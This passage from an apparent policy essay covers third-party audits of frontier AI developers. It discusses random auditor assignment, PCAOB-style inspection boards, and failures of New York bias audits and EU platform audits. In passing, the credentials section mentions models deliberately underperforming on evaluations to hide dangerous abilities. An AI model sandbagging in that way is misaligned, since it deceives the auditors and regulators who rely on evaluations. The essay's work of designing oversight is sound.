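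| Eligible firms | Chance of the same auditor next year | Chance of the same auditor three years running |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 4% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 33% | 11% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

A plant in Gujarat had little reason to befriend its auditor, because it would probably not have the same one the following year. The developer in this example will get A or B every year, so it has reason to befriend both. If the law also prohibited the same firm from auditing a developer two years in a row, A and B would alternate, and everyone would know the order in advance.

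The order of the draw also matters. If each firm can do two audits a year, the three firms can do six, enough for five developers. But if the developer that owns part of C draws last, the other four may already have taken all of A's and B's audits, leaving only C. The assigner should therefore start with the developer that has the fewest eligible auditors.

Developers could also create conflicts on purpose. Under a strict rule on shareholdings, a developer that feared an audit by B could offer to invest $1 million in it. If B accepted, it would be disqualified and the developer would be certain to get A. The pool should require firms on its list to refuse new investments and side contracts from any developer they might audit. It should also decide which existing ties disqualify a firm. If every agreement to do assessments inside a developer did so, METR, Apollo and Transluce could not audit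 OpenAI.

Assigning auditors still helps when the draw is between only two firms, or when there is no draw, because the developer cannot dismiss the auditor, bargain over its fee or replace it with a firm outside the list. With so few firms, the assigner could reasonably match them to developers by skill and use a draw only to choose between equally suitable ones. It should announce the matches at the start of the year, before anyone knows which models will be ready or which findings will be awkward. A developer in a hurry to release a model would then already have an auditor.

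Developers might cooperate less with an auditor they did not choose. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Johnson that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment is only a legal requirement, which makes it harder for assessors to win support for deeper changes. This is a good reason to let developers keep inviting evaluators such as METR for research and advice, but have someone else pick the firm that signs the yearly audit.

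## Licensing auditors and enlarging the pool

Whoever chooses an auditor needs a list of qualified firms, and someone has to decide which firms to add and remove. Two recent laws required audits of algorithms without setting up a body to maintain such a list. New York City has required bias audits of hiring software since 2023, and at least one auditor used randomly generated scores. The European Union required audits of the largest online platforms, and three big accounting firms did 17 of the first 19, often accepting a platform's own definition of what the law required. Auditors appeared quickly in both cases, so a legal duty can create a supply of auditors, but many of the audits were poor. Licensing would have helped only if someone had kept checking licensed firms' work.

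### From registration to loss of a licence

An authority can control auditors in four steps.

| Step | What the authority examines | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Names, services and written procedures | Firms that nobody could identify or complain about | Incompetent firms with tidy paperwork |
| Accreditation | Staff, methods and ties to clients | Firms without the skills or independence to start | Firms that qualify and then do careless work |
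| Inspection | A sample of finished audits | Conclusions that rest on too little evidence | Facts that the developer hid from the auditor |
| Discipline | Serious or repeated breaches | Firms that would otherwise carry on | Any breach that inspectors never found |

California has taken the first step, and its voluntary tier of independent verification organisations is part of the second. Registered auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, according to Mondaq, so an inspector could reopen an old audit after an accident. The state can investigate an alleged violation, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. But someone has to allege the violation first, and outsiders who never see the evidence behind an audit will rarely have grounds to. Routine inspection solves this because it doesn't depend on complaints.

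### The accounting oversight board

The usual model for inspecting auditors is the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created it through the Sarbanes–Oxley Act because accountants had largely regulated themselves before Enron collapsed. It registers the firms that audit listed companies, sets auditing standards, inspects audits and disciplines firms, according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026). The SEC appoints its members and approves its budget. The 2026 budget is $362.1 million, including $306 million from a fee on listed companies and brokers, according to Newsfile's *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026).

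The board inspects firms with at least 100 listed clients every year and smaller ones at least every three years. Its inspectors look for audits in which the firm signed its opinion without enough evidence. Such a deficiency doesn't necessarily mean the client's accounts were wrong. The firm has 30 days to challenge a draft before the board publishes the report. Criticisms of a firm's general quality control stay private at first, but the board publishes them if the firm doesn't fix the problems within 12 months. In September it published such criticisms from two earlier reports (PCAOB, 2026). The threat of publication gives firms a reason to fix the problems that a one-time fine would not.

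Inspectors from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) found serious deficiencies in 26% of the audits they examined at the four largest firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) in 2023, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. At EY, the rate fell from 37% to 5% in two years. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) estimates a 1 in 14,000 chance that the latest overall drop was luck. Either the firms suddenly improved a great deal, or the PCAOB became more lenient.

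There is circumstantial evidence of leniency. In 2025 the House passed a bill that would have abolished the board, though the Senate removed that part. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget by 9.4%. The new chairman had spent 40 years at EY. The board dated two of the four reports May 21 and EY's July 22, which could mean that EY had challenged the draft of its report. The board also didn't publish a study explaining the improvement, though it had published one the year before. CLS Blue Sky Blog admits that this is speculation, since the law keeps the exchanges between firms and inspectors secret.

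Inspectors still find faults in many audits. BDO and Grant Thornton, the next two firms, had deficiency rates of 34% and 33% in the same year (Flook, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). Inspectors also faulted 66% of the brokerage firm audits they selected (Bloomberg Tax, *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says*, 2026). These figures are consistent with real improvement at the largest firms, but also with favouritism towards them. Either way, more than 20 years of inspections have not made poor audits rare.

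### An oversight board for AI auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. It would accredit audit firms, inspect their work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. It would also draft standards for governments to approve. As a nonprofit, it could pay staff more than a government does. Its inspectors would sometimes have a second auditor redo an audit with the same access, and would measure how often auditors given the same evidence reach the same conclusion.

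The board would be tiny compared with the PCAOB, which can sample dozens of audits at each large firm. The Illinois duty may produce about five audits a year in total. Repeating a fifth of the work on five light yearly checks would take less than one full-time inspector, and doing the same for 20 deep audits would take the nine people already estimated for repeat checks. The board could therefore review every audit. It would do better to publish each finding than a deficiency rate, which would mean little because one bad audit in five would move it from zero to 20%.

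Small size also makes capture easier. Nine inspectors would know most of the people they inspected and might hope to work for them. Brundage and colleagues would give many of the board's seats to people from outside both AI and auditing, and vary its sources of funding. They would also let several governments appoint and remove members, so that no single government could do what the SEC has done to the PCAOB. Sharing that power is attractive but would take time, because governments would have to agree on a charter, and an American state may not want foreign appointees deciding who can audit under its law. A state could start sooner by keeping its own list and adopting the board's inspection findings as evidence.

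The PCAOB's recent troubles suggest two more safeguards for a board overseeing AI auditors. The board should publish how many findings it dropped between the draft and the final report, and why, without naming the client. It should also bar members from decisions about a former employer. Its reports should include breaches of independence rules that auditors disclose voluntarily, as the PCAOB's have since 2023. *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms* (Ellis, 2026) describes a report in which Deloitte Canada disclosed that a member of an audit team had investments in audit clients. If that happens at an established firm with compliance staff, a young AI evaluator will probably have similar cases to report.

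### Bias audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor test them for bias every year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum.

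Few employers published anything. *Null Compliance* (2024) describes a study in which 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Only 267 of the employers had openings within the city's jurisdiction when a student looked, and those accounted for 14 of the reports, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. The rest may not have broken the law, because employers decide for themselves whether a tool influences hiring enough to be covered. An outsider therefore cannot tell an exempt company from one that is ignoring the law. Illinois should largely avoid this problem because its thresholds for computing and revenue are numerical.

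The audits that did appear were often weak. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) examined all 116 they could find, which came from 11 auditors. Some used invented data, including random scores for imaginary applicants and data that gave every group the same selection rate. Several employers' reports had identical results, apparently from the same analysis. In 54% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was above one, which cannot happen if the auditor follows the city's definition. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it failed a tool.

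Missing data can change the result substantially. Suppose 20 more people had applied in the example above without stating their sex, and all were women whom the tool rejected. The selection rate for women would then be 40 out of 120, or 33%, and the impact ratio would fall from 0.8 to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, 70% of the impact ratios for which they had the necessary figures could be below 0.8. If applicants with missing data resembled the others, the share would be 28%. Some applicants' race or sex was missing in 83% of the audits.

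The city did little to correct this. Its consumer agency reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The State Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The agency had not consulted the city's technology office. It also relied on complaints, yet three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. An inspector without technical staff can evidently miss most of the problems even in short public documents about simple ratios, and AI audits will be longer, partly secret and harder to judge.

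### Audits of large platforms in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires very large platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year. The first 19 reports appeared in late 2024. EY, Deloitte and KPMG produced 17 of them, according to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025). Many of the audit firms already had relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act’s first risk assessments*. EU rules leave each platform to verify that its auditor is capable and independent. Albert does not report what the platforms paid, so it is hard to tell whether low fees explain the limited testing.

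New York's auditors had an exact formula but poor data, while Europe's had plenty of access but no benchmark, and many avoided setting one. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) reports that EY agreed in its contract with Meta not to interpret the law, so Meta defined the vague terms and EY checked whether Meta met those definitions. Holznagel also found that EY, KPMG and Deloitte disclaimed any opinion on the design and operation of the platforms' algorithms, which create many of the risks the law addresses. Illinois auditors could also end up checking developers against the developers' own definitions, because each developer writes its own safety plan and can define terms such as "adequate safeguards" for itself.

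Auditors also gave no opinion on duties that the European Commission was already investigating. Their industry group had advised this because the Commission might hold evidence they hadn't seen. Albert suspects that they feared being sued or disciplined if the Commission later disagreed. FTI Consulting, which audited X, gave an opinion anyway and found that X had failed to assess some of its risks properly. X declined to follow the recommendations and hired BDO for the second year. BDO followed the industry group's advice and gave no opinion on those duties. X may have had other reasons for changing auditors, but the law didn't require it to explain them.

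Auditors did find fault, giving 18 of the first 19 platforms an adverse or qualified overall opinion, according to *From regulation to reality* (van Rietschoten, van Beemdelust and Klein Tank, 2024). Its writers work for KPMG, one of the auditors. Their count is compatible with Albert's finding that only X received negative conclusions on the central duties to assess and reduce risks, because a platform can pass on those duties and still fail on smaller ones.

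A platform may have fared worse because its auditors were honest about weak evidence. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. TikTok's auditors admitted that they could not verify how its recommendation settings had worked throughout the year, and TikTok got a negative conclusion. YouTube got a positive conclusion even though its auditors gave no method or error rate when they reported success at separating children from adults.

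### Signs of a weak audit

A careful reader of the published report can spot most of these faults. The next table lists them as checks for an audit of a frontier developer.

| Sign | Example | What to check in an AI audit |
|---|---|---|
| The client defines the standard | Meta's auditors took a user's stated age as "reasonable certainty" about it | Who decided what counts as a dangerous ability |
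| The data could not reveal a fault | Random scores in New York | Whether the tested model had the released version's tools and settings |
| Different products get the same text | The Facebook and Instagram reports were nearly identical | Which tests the auditor ran on each model |
| The hardest part is missing | No opinion on how algorithms work | Whether the audit leaves out training or internal use |
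| A claim has no number behind it | YouTube's age checks | How many cases the auditor tested, and how many failed |
| A critical auditor disappears | X replaced FTI Consulting | Why each previous auditor left |

When an auditor clearly states what it could not establish, that is usually a good sign. A regulator that punishes such statements will get fewer of them, so before penalizing an auditor it should find out whether the developer withheld the evidence or nobody could have obtained it.

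### What credentials test

Existing credentials cover parts of the job. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, covers matters such as the competence of their staff and how they conduct audits. A body that meets the standard should be able to check whether a company has assigned responsibility for AI risks and keeps proper records. It does not have to show that it can get a model to reveal a dangerous ability or tell when a model is deliberately underperforming.

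ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, offers a certificate called Advanced in AI Audit to people who already hold an auditing qualification. Its exam can show that someone knows which risks to consider and which documents to request, but not whether they would notice that a developer's list of training runs was incomplete. Neither the certificate nor the earlier qualification shows that an auditor is independent, because independence depends on the client. An auditor may, for example, own shares in one developer and have no ties to another.

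More certificates will not necessarily help. Faveri, Auld and Renckens (2024) warn in *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* that organisations selling credentials could compete by making them cheaper and faster to earn. They want governments to set minimum training requirements. Brundage and colleagues suggest a basic accreditation in AI, audit methods and ethics, with separate endorsements for specialties such as biosecurity or information security. The separate endorsements would stop a firm from using its record in one area to win work in another.

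A practical exam would test more of what matters. The accrediting body could give each team an old model, a safety plan and a year of records with ten planted faults, such as an omitted release or a test run on the wrong version. Accountants and specialists would tend to miss different faults, so a firm that failed could try again with a partner. The body would have to plant new faults each year, because firms would soon learn the old ones.

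### Ways to add auditors

The times below are rough estimates, because nobody has tried most of these measures on frontier AI audits.

| Measure | Time before it helps | Main risk to quality |
|---|---|---|
| Joint teams | 3–6 months | Each partner assumes that the other checked the difficult part |
| Training academics | 6–12 months for narrow tasks, 2 years or more to lead | Trainees need supervision and may want jobs at developers |
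| Public money | 1–3 years for staff, sooner for computing | Firms hire faster than they can train |
| Limits on auditors' liability | 1–2 years by law, weeks by contract | Auditors take less care |
| Phased duties | Immediate | Later phases never arrive |
| Shared audits | 1–2 years | One mistake spreads to every jurisdiction |
| AI tools for routine checks | Weeks to months | The tools process bad data without noticing |

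Joint teams are the best choice for the first Illinois audits because they need no new law and little training. The lead firm should take responsibility for the whole audit, including the parts it subcontracts. It also needs to see the results of any separate security audit, because otherwise both audits could miss an attack that combines a stolen password with a flaw in the model.

Academics could add a useful number of hours. If 40 doctoral students each worked for two months a year, they would supply 80 person-months, as much as about seven full-time auditors. But if each month of their work took a week of supervision by an experienced auditor, they would use more than 18 months of the scarcest labour. Brundage and colleagues would let people without accreditation do limited technical work under a qualified lead, so students could start before they finished training. Students should not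 audit a developer while applying for a job there.

Public money can pay for more than salaries. NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) lists education, research, prizes, datasets, computing and help with access to systems. Computing and access would help existing teams immediately, while METR's experience suggests that hiring with new donations is slow. NTIA also wanted the government to be able to evaluate AI itself, in case private auditors fell short.

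Liability is an obstacle for small firms. An auditor paid $1 million could face a claim for many times that amount if a model caused a disaster, or if a developer's shares fell after a harsh report. Brundage and colleagues fear that auditors would then refuse the riskiest systems. The silence of the European auditors suggests that auditors might also accept the work but avoid the riskiest questions. A good limit on liability would protect auditors who follow published standards and act in good faith, but not those who ignore evidence. It should leave the developer liable, so that victims can still recover their losses. Developers can promise now, without waiting for legislation, not to sue evaluators or suspend their accounts for honest testing.

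Phasing in audit requirements gives auditors time to learn. The Illinois requirement starts in 2028, so developers could commission trial audits in 2027, when they wouldn't be penalized if a method failed. Legislators should write the date of each later phase into the law, or developers will have a reason to argue every year that auditors aren't ready.

Sharing audits across jurisdictions reduces the total work. Suppose that three jurisdictions each required a yearly check of the same five developers, and that each check took eight person-months. Separate audits would take 120 person-months, or about 11 full-time people. If the other two jurisdictions accepted the first one's audit as a base and each needed only two more person-months per developer, the total would be 60 person-months, or between five and six people. Mondaq reports that California's SB 813 lets auditors reuse work done for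 substantially similar requirements, after an analysis of the gaps. The base audit should meet the strictest jurisdiction's rules on independence, because otherwise developers would commission it wherever the rules were weakest.

AI tools are most useful for checks with a definite answer, such as whether every release has a test report and an approval dated before it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their company built to run the tests required in New York. While building it, they found problems with the reliability of the data, which automation doesn't solve, because software would calculate impact ratios correctly even from random scores. An auditor who uses a developer's own model to read that developer's records should also recheck a sample with a competitor's model, in case the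 first one misses faults in itself or in related models.

### Twelve candidate firms

Suppose 12 firms apply to audit one developer. The regulator requires each firm to pass a practical exam and to earn less than 15% of its income from the developer. Neither the firm nor anyone on its proposed team may own shares in the developer.

| Firms | Exam | Income from the developer | Shares in the developer |
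|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | Pass | Below 15% | None |
| D | Pass | 22% | None |
| E | Pass | 40% | Two senior auditors |
| F | Pass | Below 15% | One engineer |
| G | Pass | Below 15% | The firm itself |
| H, I, J, K, L | Fail | Below 15% | None |

Seven firms pass the exam. The revenue limit then excludes D and E, and the share ban excludes F and G, leaving A, B and C.

The regulator could use waivers to bring back two more auditors, D and F. D could have three years to get the developer's share of its income below 15%, if it published that share in every report. F's engineer could brief the team and then leave, with the holding disclosed. E has two serious conflicts, so even with disclosure, readers would have little reason to believe a favourable report. G should sell its shares, since Illinois would bar it anyway. Waivers can't help H to L, because they lack skills that disclosure can't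 supply. H could hire specialists from A and pass the exam as a joint team, but the developer would then be choosing between two firms that relied on the same people.

With the waivers, five firms are eligible instead of three. If the regulator drew one at random each year, the chance of drawing the same auditor two years in a row would fall from 33% to 20%. But 40% of the time, the developer's auditor would be D or F, which have known weaknesses. That is not worth the added risk while A, B and C have time to do the work. The regulator should draw from those three first and use D or F only if all three are busy or have acquired conflicts of their own. Each waiver should expire after one audit, so that D and F still have a reason to fix their weaknesses.
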